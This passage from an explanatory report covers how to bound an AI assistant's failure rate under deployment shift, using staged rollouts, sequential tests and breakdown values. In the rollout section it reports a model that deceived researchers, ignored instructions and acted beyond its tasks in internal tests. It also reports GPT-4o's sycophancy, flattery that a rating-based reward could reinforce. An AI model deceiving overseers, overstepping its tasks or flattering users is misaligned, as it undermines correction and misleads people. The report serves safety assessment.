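When each cost grows in proportion to the size of the error, there is a standard solution from inventory planning, where a shop must order stock before it knows the demand. The best value is the quantile

cost of guessing too low / (cost of guessing too low + cost of guessing too high),

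with both costs measured per unit of error. For the pooled estimate of account actions, this gives:

| Cost of guessing too low, relative to too high | Quantile | Assumed share of account actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 0.4% |
| 3 times | 75% | 0.8% |
| 9 times | 90% | 1.4% |
| 19 times | 95% | 2.0% |

Because failed account actions do so much harm, the developer would probably choose one of the higher values. At 2%, the bound is about 10 serious failures per 1,000 requests, twice the tolerance.

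Extra tests can again make up for an uncertain forecast. Six more successful tests of account actions, for a total of 12, would lower the bound for a 2% share to just under 5 per 1,000. The 99th percentile of the lognormal curve is a 3.9% share, which would take 24 tests in total to cover. When so few extra tests are needed, running them is a better use of time than debating whether to use the 90th or 95th percentile.

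The calculation is different if the only options are to release now or wait. The original six tests give a 17% chance that the share will exceed 1%. Releasing now has the lower expected loss if exceeding that limit would be less than about six times as bad as waiting.

### A fixed radius or robust satisficing

When the developer can still change how the model is trained, it can use the forecast in either of the two training methods mentioned at the start. One guards against every shift within a fixed radius. The other, robust satisficing, starts from a tolerable loss, τ, and looks for the model with the smallest k such that

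loss ≤ τ + k × distance from the training data

under every possible distribution. The developer must still choose τ, but a tolerable loss has a more concrete meaning than a radius.

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published limits on the extra loss each method can incur under shift. With a fixed radius, only the part of the shift beyond the radius adds to the limit, but a larger radius brings a larger penalty for caution. With satisficing, the whole shift adds to the limit, but at a lower rate. Their paper gives a simple example with a fixed radius of 0.5 and a satisficing tolerance of 0.6. If the true shift is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 with the fixed radius and 0.8 with satisficing. If the true shift is 3, the limits are 3.0 and 1.8.

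The fixed radius is suited to cases when the developer knows the size of a shift but not its direction. The developer sets the radius to that size, so the set contains the true deployment conditions. In a simulation of stocking two products, in which demand shifted in 500 random directions, the fixed radius generally led to lower losses than satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training with no protection against shift.

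Satisficing can do better when the direction of the shift is known but the developer badly underestimates its size. In theory, satisficing has the advantage when the guessed size is at most 1 − k/L times the true size, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise with distance. If k is half of L, the true shift must be at least twice the guess.

The simulation results were more mixed. Both methods tend to protect the product whose shortages cost more. If demand rose mostly for that product, satisficing could do better after a severe underestimate. If demand rose mostly for the other product, satisficing quickly got worse as the assumed size increased.

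Li and colleagues also simulated ten shops that could order stock in advance or pay 30 per unit for emergency supplies. When advance orders cost 5 per unit and the planners greatly underestimated the rise in demand, satisficing had lower total costs than a fixed radius. When they overestimated the rise, the fixed radius led to so much stock that it cost more than no protection. When advance orders cost 20 per unit, satisficing cost more than the fixed radius after an overestimate.

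The preview resembles the case where the direction of the shift is known but its size is uncertain, because the share of account actions will almost certainly rise and the estimate of how far relies heavily on one earlier launch. These results apply to the assistant only by analogy, since it is already trained. But the developer can still follow the satisficing approach by checking how fast the guarantee weakens as the shift grows. With six tests, each additional percentage point of account actions adds about 5 serious failures per 1,000 requests to the bound, while with 12 tests it would add at most 2.5.

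## Measuring shift during a staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a new version to a small group first and to larger groups later, deciding at each stage whether to continue, stop or return to the previous version. Developers mainly do this to limit the damage from a bad release. The early stages are also the first chance to observe deployment conditions directly, so the developer can use them to measure the shift from training and revise its forecast before general release.

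### What each kind of stage reveals

| Stage | Source of requests | What it reveals about the usage profile | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | New types of request | The mix of requests from everyone else |
| Shadow running | Copies of live requests | The current profile | Changes that the new version causes |
| Small random share | Randomly chosen accounts | How the new version changes the profile | Seasons, attackers and habits that come later |
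| Expansion by region or customer type | One group at a time | How much profiles differ between groups | Groups that have not joined yet |

An AI company's staff send many coding requests and know the product's limits, so their usage poorly predicts the public's. Internal use is better for finding severe misbehaviour, but it carries its own risks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), models like GPT-6 Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use them. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned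 tasks in internal tests. Gangwar describes the October launch as cancelled, while Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026) describes a slower rollout. Internal testing exposed this behaviour but couldn't show what the public would have asked the model to do.

In shadow running, the new version answers copies of live requests while users see only the old version's replies. This is replay without the delay, so the requests are always current. With an agent, the developer has to block or simulate the actions and then judge what effects they would have had. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with self-driving cars. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was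 necessary.

Engineers call a release to a small random share of users a canary test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix runs one as an experiment, with some users on the new version and a control group on a copy of the old one. The control group lets the developer separate the effect of the release from background drift. Suppose health questions rise from 8% to 10% of requests in the control group and from 8% to 11% among accounts with the new version. Of that 3-point rise, 2 points come from the season or something else outside the product, and 1 comes from the new version. The developer should assign whole accounts instead of single requests, so that each user stays on one version for the weeks that habits take to form.

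Expanding by customer type gives the developer more control over who uses the system. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). One group's use may be a poor guide to the next group's, but differences between groups show how much use can vary. If account actions make up 0.5% of use in one region and 1.5% in another, the developer shouldn't assume 0.5% for a third.

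### Updating the estimate of account actions

Suppose the assistant's developer gives the new version to a random 1% of accounts and, within that group, opens the limited preview to the same fraction of accounts as it plans to at general release. Of the first 2,000 requests, 14 are account actions, a share of 0.7% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 1.2%.

The experts' pooled estimate had a median of 0.4% and implied an 83% chance that the share would stay below 1%, the breakdown value. The developer can combine it with the count on a logarithmic scale:

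1. The experts' estimate has a standard deviation of 0.98 on this scale. The count has one of about 1/√14, or 0.27.
2. Weight each source by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. The weights are about 1 and 14, so the count supplies 93% of the total.
3. The combined median is 0.67% and the combined standard deviation is 0.26.
4. The 1% limit is 1.53 standard deviations above the median, which gives a 94% chance of staying below it.

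This method approximates the uncertainty in the count by a bell curve. The exact calculation gives about 95%.

The expected share has risen, but the estimated chance of staying below the limit has risen too, because the rollout has made very high shares much less likely. With a stricter limit, that chance would have fallen. If the developer reserves 0.2% of use for unknown types of request, the breakdown value is 0.6%, and the same 14 requests reduce the chance of staying below it from 66% to 33%.

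The 94% also assumes that the 14 requests are independent. If a few users made most of them, the count is less informative. Clustering that tripled the count's variance would lower the chance to about 86%. The developer should report how many accounts the requests came from.

### Why later users may differ

The 94% applies to general release only if later users resemble the early ones. There are at least four reasons why they may not:

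- **Volunteers.** People who ask for early access are often keener or more skilled than average. Choosing accounts at random solves this problem, as long as the developer counts every chosen account, including those that never try the feature.
- **Season.** A rollout in October contains no winter. The control group shows how the current season affects use, but not what the next one will do.
- **Attackers.** A new feature becomes a more attractive target as more people use it. Attackers may open their accounts only after general release, in which case no random sample of existing accounts can include them.
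- **Learning.** Users who find that account actions work may hand over more of them.

Random assignment solves only the first problem. The developer can measure learning by comparing the earliest accounts' later weeks with their first weeks. If account actions grow by half as people gain experience, the combined median rises to about 1%, and the chance of staying below that limit falls from 94% to 48%.

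Users' trust can also make a system look safer than it is. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues against basing safety claims on the falling rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars, because drivers who trust the car may watch it less closely. Similarly, users may cancel fewer of the assistant's actions because they have stopped checking them.

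When the developer can't estimate each effect separately, it can allow for a difference in either direction between early and later use. In the table, a typical difference is one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale.

| Typical difference between early and later shares | Chance that the later share stays below 1% |
| --- | --- |
| None | 94% |
| A factor of 1.5 | 86% |
| A factor of 2 | 83% |

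If the typical difference between early and later users is a factor of 2, the chance is no higher than it was before the rollout. A larger sample would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty would come from that difference. Past launches are the best guide to its size, if the developer kept the early figures.

### Choosing the size, length and measurements

The precision of an estimated share depends mostly on how many of the rare requests the developer sees. With 14 account actions, the 95% interval extends by a factor of about 1.7 in each direction. Narrowing that to a factor of 1.3 takes 56, or about 8,000 requests at the same share. A bigger stage also exposes more people to serious failures. If these occurred at the tolerated rate of 5 per 1,000, there would be about 10 in 2,000 requests and 40 in 8,000.

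Each stage should last a whole number of weeks, because weekday and weekend use differ. It should also last long enough for complaints to arrive. Someone may not notice for a month that the assistant deleted a folder, and after a three-day stage the developer would count that action as a success.

At each stage, the developer should measure:

- the share of each class, using the same classifier as for the drift records;
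- the share of requests that fit no class;
- the failure rate in a random sample of requests that people have checked;
- how all of these change with the age of the account.

Comparing only averages can miss important changes in use. Netflix measures how long a title takes to start after a viewer presses play. Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of these delays because the average can stay the same while more viewers face very long waits, which the company's engineers consider a severe fault. Similarly, the assistant's average number of actions per account could stay the same even if a few accounts ran hundreds a day.

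OpenAI reversed a rollout in April 2025 after measuring the wrong things. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over a Thursday and Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the update had made the model sycophantic. For example, it validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

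In an earlier stage, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. One of its measures was how often users gave a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The update had also added a training reward based on those ratings, so flattery could improve both the reward and the test result, regardless of sample size.

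The stage was also a poor guide to longer use. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI also says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a priority. Tracking the share of such requests would have given it a reason to test for sycophancy. The company has since planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. The volunteers may give useful comments, but their usage will not be representative.

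### Stopping rules for repeated looks

A developer wants to check results often so that it can stop a bad release early. A standard statistical test is valid for only one check, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the developer applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers were checking standard tests repeatedly, and replaced those tests with sequential ones, whose false-alarm rate stays below its limit even if someone checks after every observation.

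A simple sequential test for the share of account actions uses two scores. Both start at 1, and the developer updates them after every request.

| Score | After an account action, multiply by | After any other request, multiply by | Decision if it reaches 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence that the share is too high | 2 | 0.98/0.99 | Stop expanding |
| Evidence that the share is low enough | 0.5 | 0.995/0.99 | Continue |

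The multipliers compare a share of 1% with shares of 2% and 0.5%. If the true share is 1% or less, the first score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks it. If the true share is 1% or more, the second score likewise keeps the chance of continuing the rollout to at most 1 in 20.

After 14 account actions in 2,000 requests, the first score is about 0.00003 and the second about 1.4, so the developer should keep the stage running. This rule is more demanding than the 94% estimate because it limits the error rate without relying on what the experts believed. The second score would take about 1,300 requests on average to reach 20 if the true share were 0.4%, and about 20,000 if it were 0.7%.

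A test that can stop only by raising an alarm might never end if the release is sound. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a rule that lets the test conclude any difference is too small to matter and sets a maximum sample size. The assistant's developer could set a maximum of 20,000 requests and decide beforehand what to do if neither score has reached 20 by then. Running the six extra tests of account actions described earlier would probably be easier than waiting.

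Developers can shorten a test by statistically adjusting for what they already know. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shows that such an adjustment reduces the time that streaming canary tests need. For the assistant, the developer could adjust for each account's earlier usage. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops sequential tests for comparing event counts between versions, which would suit a comparison with the control group.

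A long quiet period can delay an alarm. Suppose attackers arrive after the first 2,000 requests and raise the share of account actions to 4%. A new score would reach 20 after about 170 more requests, but the existing score, starting from 0.00003, would need about 750. To address this in their own test, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe repeatedly starting new copies of it and raising an alarm when any copy does. Each added copy increases the chance of a false alarm. If the developer starts a new score each week for ten weeks, raising the threshold from 20 to 200 keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%.

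Without any such calculation, the developer can decide in advance to pause the rollout after a single irreversible failure, such as the deletion of a customer's only copy of its records.

### How much failure-free use supports a claim

When a rollout stage includes a random share of users, their requests already have that stage's usage profile, so the developer doesn't have to match it. If the developer checked 2,000 of these requests and found no serious failures, the earlier formula would give an upper limit of 1.5 serious failures per 1,000 requests, with 95% confidence.

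If the profile then shifts, the bound again depends on how many account actions the developer has checked. If none of the 14 actions from the rollout failed seriously, they bring the total from 6 to 20 and raise the breakdown value from 1% to about 3.3%. In this example, the rollout strengthens the guarantee more by adding tests than by narrowing the forecast.

Ordinary use also tends to reveal the failures that people are most likely to meet. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Targeted tests could find many such faults without making the system much safer in practice. However, Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither targeted testing nor testing through ordinary use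 is always better.

Counting failure-free uses becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, reduce this number by taking account of evidence from before the road tests. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, works as follows:

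1. The assessor states a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The goal is stricter than the limit p that the company wants to claim.
2. Many probability distributions fit that one statement. The method uses whichever leaves the least confidence in the claim after the observed results.
3. If there were no failures, that distribution puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p.
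4. Updating it with n failure-free uses gives 95% confidence once n reaches about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

The next table applies the formula to both systems. The target for the car is to be 100 times safer than human drivers. The target for the assistant is a hypothetical 0.5 serious failures per 1,000 requests, and the claimed rate is the usual 5 per 1,000.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Fatality-free miles | Failure-free requests |
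| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 69 million | 166 |
| 50% | 273 million | 653 |
| 10% | 476 million | 1,140 |
| Standard calculation, no prior | 275 million | 598 |

The method is conservative about everything except the prior confidence, θ. If θ is 95%, the method requires no driving at all, so the quality of the evidence for θ matters more than the mileage. For a car, that evidence could come from a simple emergency-braking system that engineers can verify separately from the machine-learning software. A comparable safeguard for the assistant would be ordinary code that asks for confirmation before every deletion. No amount of failure-free use can support a limit stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has made no claim about failure rates below that goal.

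### From one stage to the next

At each stage, the developer needs to know how much further use the results so far can justify. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, answer this for self-driving vehicles. They start from a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause a mishap, and they assume the least favourable failure rate for a faulty system. If the prior probability is 90%, past use without a mishap gives at least a 94% chance that five times as much further use will also be free of mishaps. The 94% figure comes from the worst case, in which a faulty system had about a 70% chance of getting through the past use without a mishap and has a 16% chance of getting through the next period.

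The horizon is an amount of use, so a growing rollout reaches it quickly. Suppose the assistant serves 1% of traffic for 14 days without a mishap. The horizon is then five times that use, which is 70 days at 1% of traffic, 7 days at 10%, or 17 hours at 100%. If the developer first spends 7 days at 10% without a mishap, the horizon at full traffic grows from 17 hours to about 4 days. Bishop and colleagues calculate that for a vehicle fleet growing at a constant rate, a year of safe operation justifies about another year and a half, instead of the five years it would justify if the fleet stayed the same size.

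The result is sensitive to both the prior probability and the required confidence. Raising the required confidence from 94% to 95% reduces the horizon from five times past use to about three. With a prior of 50%, the horizon is only a fifth of past use.

Bishop and colleagues doubt that a complex machine-learning system could be free of faults, though they also consider systems that fail very rarely. Under their basic method, a single failure removes all confidence in future operation. The method therefore suits catastrophic failures, such as mass deletion of customers' files, better than the errors an assistant makes every day. It also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, so developers still need to forecast deployment shift. Updating the model interrupts the count unless the developer can show that the update did not make the system less safe.

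In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They argue that this rule discards useful evidence, and they study cases where the new conditions are probably no harder than the old ones. A developer can create such a case by making an early rollout stage harder than later use is expected to be. If requests from the riskiest classes are more common in that stage than in later use, and the failure rate within each class stays the same, the overall failure rate should be no higher after release.

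For the assistant, that means inviting people who will use account actions heavily. This stage would test well for failures but greatly overstate the share of account actions, so the developer also needs a random group to measure the profile.

All these methods depend on what the logs record. Salako and Muhammad examine logs that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but after even one, an analysis that ignores the type of failure can be far too optimistic. In one scenario, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring 95% confidence then takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions if the analysis accounts for the type, roughly a thousand times as many as if it doesn't. Under weaker prior evidence, no number of further correct decisions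 is enough. The assessor may have had grounds to think that a good monitor would almost never make that kind of error, so a single one is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. The assistant's logs should likewise distinguish a needless refusal from a wrong deletion.

Salako and Muhammad also show that when successive outcomes may not be independent, the confidence justified by failure-free use rises at first, then falls towards zero as that use accumulates. A very long run of successes could mean that the system is reliable, or that conditions have stayed easy the whole time. For the assistant, ten weeks before any attackers arrive would look the same in the logs as ten weeks of successfully resisting attacks. The developer can tell these apart only by recording the conditions as well as the outcomes, including how many requests each week were attempted attacks.

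## Reporting a guarantee whose key parameter is a guess

After the rollout, the assistant's developer has a guarantee that holds while account actions make up at most about 1% of use, and a forecast of whether they will stay within that limit. The person who decides on general release may have worked on neither and will rely on a written report. Research papers often state such results in phrases like "robust up to ρ = 0.1", which help only readers who know whether 0.1 is a large shift.

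If ρ is the chi-square divergence between usage profiles, 0.1 could be very large or far too small for the assistant. In the invented drift record, seven of the eight quarterly shifts had a divergence below 0.004, so a guarantee up to 0.1 would cover a divergence about 30 times the largest of those seven. In the other quarter, account actions launched, and the divergence was infinite because nobody had used them before.

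The phrase also doesn't specify which kinds of requests may become more common. Starting from the preview's expected profile, a divergence of 0.1 allows 18 percentage points of requests to move from writing to general questions, which raises the bound from 1 serious failure per 1,000 requests to about 1.7. The same divergence allows only 2 points to move from writing to account actions, but that shift raises the bound to 11 per 1,000.

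A more useful report contains five things:

| What to report | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guarantee at every plausible amount of shift | Test results and the formula for the bound | Readers can't tell which part of the curve applies |
| The breakdown value | The same formula, solved for the shift | It gives no idea how likely that shift is |
| Shifts that have actually happened | Usage records, earlier launches and the rollout | A new feature may have no close precedent |
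| The chance that the assumption holds | Experts' estimates and rollout counts | A judgement can look like a measurement |
| The conditions left out | Incident records and knowledge of how the tests were made | Nobody can list them all |

### The guarantee as a curve

For the preview, the bound rises almost in a straight line as the share increases above the planned 0.2%. It is 1 serious failure per 1,000 requests at 0.2%, 2.5 at 0.5%, 5 at 1%, 10 at 2% and 25 at 5%.

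Economists have developed methods for reporting results this way. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (Masten, Poirier and Zhang, 2020) covers studies that estimate the effect of, say, a training programme without assigning people to it at random. The usual analysis assumes that among people with the same recorded characteristics, joining the programme is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. A parameter c, between 0 and 1, measures how far that assumption may fail. When c is 0, the data give a single estimate of the effect. As c grows, they give a range, which widens until it is as wide as it would be without the assumption.

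Readers will usually look at such a curve before deciding which value of c they believe. A standard 95% confidence limit is valid at one value chosen in advance, so the chance that it is wrong somewhere along the curve can be higher than 5%. Masten and colleagues therefore construct limits that hold at all values of c simultaneously.

The assistant's bound already holds for every usage profile at once. The calculation first finds the failure rates compatible with a clean test record, and only then applies the usage profile. If the true failure rates are among those found, the limit is correct whichever profile is applied. A reader can therefore pick any point on the curve without lowering the 95% confidence level.

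### The breakdown value

In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2019) start with a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it, an approach they trace to Horowitz and Manski (1995). The answer is a single breakdown value for one assumption and a curve, the breakdown frontier, for two. The conclusion holds for every combination of assumptions on one side of the frontier. On the other side, the evidence is inconclusive, so the conclusion could still be true.

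"Inference on Breakdown Frontiers" applies the method to data on how serving as a child soldier in Uganda affected later wages. The analysis first assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, becoming a soldier was as good as random. It also assumes that each person would have had the same rank in the wage distribution whether or not they served. Some strong conclusions held even when the second assumption failed by a fairly large amount, but not necessarily when the first did, and a single breakdown value would have hidden that difference.

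The preview also has a frontier, because its guarantee depends on how many requests are of an unknown type as well as on the share of account actions. If the developer assumes that the assistant fails on all requests of an unknown type, the frontier is as follows:

| Requests of unknown type | Breakdown value for account actions | Chance of staying below it, after the rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
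| None | 1.0% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 75% |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 33% |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 2% |

Each additional 0.1 percentage points of unknown requests lowers the maximum share of account actions the claim allows by 0.2 points. If unknown requests exceed 0.4%, the claim is unsupported even if account actions stay at their planned share.

The 94% therefore depends on there being almost no unknown requests. Even if every one of the 2,000 requests in the rollout fitted one of the five classes, unknown requests could still make up as much as 0.15% of use, by the rule of three. At that level, the breakdown value is 0.7% and the chance of staying below it is 56%.

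Similarly, if account actions fail twice as often in use as they would under test conditions, the breakdown value halves to 0.5%.

### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, put breakdown values on a scale from 0 to 1. They look for the distribution closest to the data that would overturn a finding, for example by changing the sign of an effect. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the data, then

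s = exp(−D).

An s-value near 1 means that a very small shift could overturn the finding, and an s-value of 0 means that no shift of the kind considered could.

They demonstrate it on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets constructed to have almost the same fitted line. All four have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002. The slope could vanish under a shift in the first two datasets, which have s-values of 0.465 and 0.63, but not in the last two, which both have s-values of 0. The p-value can't distinguish the two groups because it measures only the uncertainty from having a limited sample.

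The s-value can also be restricted to one kind of shift. If only the input distribution may change, the s-value of the first dataset falls from 0.465 to 0. A developer can calculate restricted s-values for several variables to see which kind of change threatens a claim most.

For the preview, the nearest profile at which the guarantee fails has account actions at 1% and the other classes in their original proportions. The divergence is

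0.01 × ln(0.01/0.002) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.998) = 0.0081,

which gives an s-value of 0.992. Gupta and Rothenhäusler recommend treating anything above 0.6 as a sign of instability, so by their rule the guarantee is extremely fragile. Yet the forecast after the rollout gives it a 94% chance of holding.

The rule is also too strict for health questions. If the share of account actions stays fixed, the guarantee would fail only if health questions grew from 7.8% to 39% of use. The s-value for that shift is 0.69, which still counts as unstable under the rule, although health questions never exceeded 10% in the drift record.

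Gupta and Rothenhäusler base the 0.6 threshold on their experience and say that thresholds should generally depend on the shift one expects. They expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking, which works well here because the s-values correctly rank account actions as a weaker point than health questions. But a rare class can grow many times over with a very small divergence, so claims about rare classes tend to have s-values close to 1 whether or not that growth is likely.

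### Comparing the breakdown value with real shifts

Benchmarking means comparing the shift that would break a guarantee with shifts that have been measured. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, does this for a job-training experiment at 16 US sites. Huang uses data on 636 women in Omaha to predict the programme's average effect at the other 15 sites. After reweighting the Omaha women to resemble those elsewhere, Huang estimates an effect on earnings of $1,360.

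The reweighting might have missed a relevant characteristic, such as motivation. Huang calculates a "robustness value" of 0.41, which means that the error from the missing characteristic would have to explain 41% of the variation in the correct weights and 41% of the variation in the programme's effect to reduce the estimate to zero. Huang says that whether this is a lot depends on what researchers find plausible.

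To provide a basis for comparison, Huang leaves out each recorded characteristic in turn and measures how much difference it makes. A missing characteristic would have to be more than twice as strong as race, or about three to four times as strong as age or previous earnings, to reduce the estimate to zero. The other sites ran the same experiment, so the prediction can be checked. The actual effect there was $1,250, so the estimate was $110 too high. This is encouraging, but it is only one site, and the estimate without reweighting, $1,110, was nearly as accurate.

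The comparison is less favourable for the assistant's preview. Its breakdown value is 1%, and the share measured in the rollout was 0.7%, but account actions reached 2% in the quarter of their earlier launch, a shift large enough to break the guarantee.

That launch isn't directly comparable, because a limited preview reaches fewer accounts. The developer should compare the number of account actions per account with access, then convert the result into a share of all use. Huang similarly warns that the effect of leaving out a recorded characteristic is on a different scale from the effect of adding a missing one, so directly substituting the first for the second can mislead.

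The choice of measure affects what a developer can compare. Owusu and Avila Márquez (2026), in *Causal Identification under Interference*, study cases where one person's treatment affects other people, as when graduates of a training programme compete with their neighbours for jobs. They measure how strongly one person's participation is linked to other people's with total variation. Because total variation can overstate the dependence that matters, they also develop narrower measures, which researchers can compare with patterns across observed groups.

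### When the customary benchmark is wrong

A widely used cut-off can still be wrong. Economists often use delta, a measure from a 2019 paper by Oster, to judge whether variables missing from a study could overturn its result. Delta compares the importance of the missing variables with that of the observed ones. By custom, a result counts as robust if its breakdown value, the delta needed to overturn it, is above 1, because the missing variables would then have to matter more than everything the researchers measured.

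Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026) tested that interpretation in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*. They imagine a researcher who observes a random half of a large pool of variables. The observed and missing halves are equally important on average, so a sensible measure should settle near 1 as the pool grows. They prove that delta can instead settle at any number if the observed variables are related to the missing ones. Delta removes from the missing variables whatever they share with the observed ones, but doesn't adjust the observed variables in the same way.

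Observed and missing variables are often related, so the usual cut-off can make a fragile result look robust or a robust one look fragile. This matters because the measure is common. Diegert and colleagues found 12 papers that calculated it in the top five economics journals in 2024 and 2025. Several other measures do settle near 1, including one that the same researchers proposed, so economists can keep the benchmark by switching to one of those.

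A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a benchmark with a known meaning, such as the ratio of the breakdown value to the largest past shift. If that ratio is 1, then by the ranking argument used for the drift record, the chance that the next shift will exceed the breakdown value is 1 in 9 with eight past shifts and 1 in 20 with 19. The report should therefore state how many past shifts the comparison uses.

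### The chance that the assumption holds

The next table gives the forecasts for several points on the curve. The pre-rollout chances come from the experts' pooled estimate, and the post-rollout chances also use the 14 account actions among the first 2,000 requests.

| Share of account actions | Serious failures per 1,000 requests, at most | Chance of staying below this share, before the rollout | After the rollout |
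| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 1% | 5 | 83% | 94% |
| 2% | 10 | 95% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 25 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A reader with a tolerance other than 5 per 1,000 can use a different row. The rollout made the claim of 5 per 1,000 more credible but a claim of 2.5 per 1,000 much less credible.

The report has to state where these probabilities came from, because readers otherwise can't tell whether one is based on five years of records or a short meeting. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that its models posed a very low risk of automating research and development. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that conclusion rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Readers who know this can ask who the 16 were and whether they had an interest in the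 answer.

### Adding the two risks

The claim of at most 5 serious failures per 1,000 requests can be wrong if account actions exceed 1% of use or if the assistant passed its tests by luck. Before the rollout, the first risk was 17% and the second was at most 5%, so the chance of at least one was at most 22%, even if the two are related. After the rollout, the first risk was 6%, which lowers the combined limit to 11%.

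These percentages mean different things, though. The 5% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rates were outside the range the tests support, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The 6% is a judgement about one future event.

The sum is easiest to interpret over a long series of releases. Suppose the developer's forecasts are well calibrated, so that events it gives a 94% chance happen 94% of the time. Then it will make a false claim in at most 11% of releases. The 11% is a share of all releases, including those that fail their tests, for which the developer makes no claim.

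The risk from a particular version that has passed also depends on how common bad versions are. Suppose a bad version seriously fails in half of its account actions, a rate that would reach the tolerance if account actions made up 1% of use. It has about a 1.6% chance of passing all six tests. If nine in ten versions were this bad and the rest never failed, about 12% of the versions that passed would be bad. If only one in ten were bad, about 0.2% would be. A developer who wants the probability that this version is bad therefore also has to estimate how common bad versions are before testing.

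Raising the tests' confidence level can weaken the overall claim, even though it sounds more reassuring. At 99% confidence, the breakdown value falls from 1% to 0.65%. The sampling risk falls to 1%, but account actions have about a 55% chance of exceeding the new limit after the rollout. The two risks then add up to 56% instead of 11%.

The six extra tests of account actions suggested earlier are a better way to reduce the total. If the assistant passes them, the breakdown value at 95% confidence rises to 2%. The chance of exceeding it after the rollout is well below 1%, so nearly all of the remaining 5% comes from sampling.

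### A full report for the preview

The developer's report could read as follows:

> We claim with 95% confidence that the new version will cause at most 5 serious failures per 1,000 requests in the thirteenth week after release, provided that account actions make up no more than 1% of use. The version passed all 3,000 tests, but only six were account actions. We planned for account actions to make up 0.2% of use, and at that share the tests support a limit of 1 serious failure per 1,000 requests. The limit rises to 2.5 if the share is 0.5%, 10 if it is 2% and 25 if it is 5%. Account actions made up 0.7% of requests in the rollout. When we first launched them, they reached 2% within a quarter, which would break this guarantee, but the preview is open to fewer accounts than that launch was. We estimate a 94% chance that the share will stay below 1%. This combines eight people's estimates from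 before the rollout, which implied a chance of 83%, with the rollout itself, in which 14 of 2,000 requests from randomly chosen accounts were account actions. The 94% assumes that later users will behave like the early ones. If the two groups typically differ by a factor of 2, the chance is 83%, and if account actions grow by half as people get used to them, it is 48%. The 94% also assumes that every request fits one of our five classes. If 0.2% of requests don't, and the assistant fails on all of them, the guarantee holds only while account actions stay below 0.6%, which has a 33% chance. We assume that each class fails as often in use as it would under test conditions, but we wrote the six tests of account actions ourselves, and real requests may be harder. If account actions fail twice as often in use, the limit on their share is 0.5%. The guarantee doesn't cover organised attacks, failures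 that our graders can't recognise, or any later change to the model, its tools or its permissions. The risk that the share exceeds 1% and the risk that the tests 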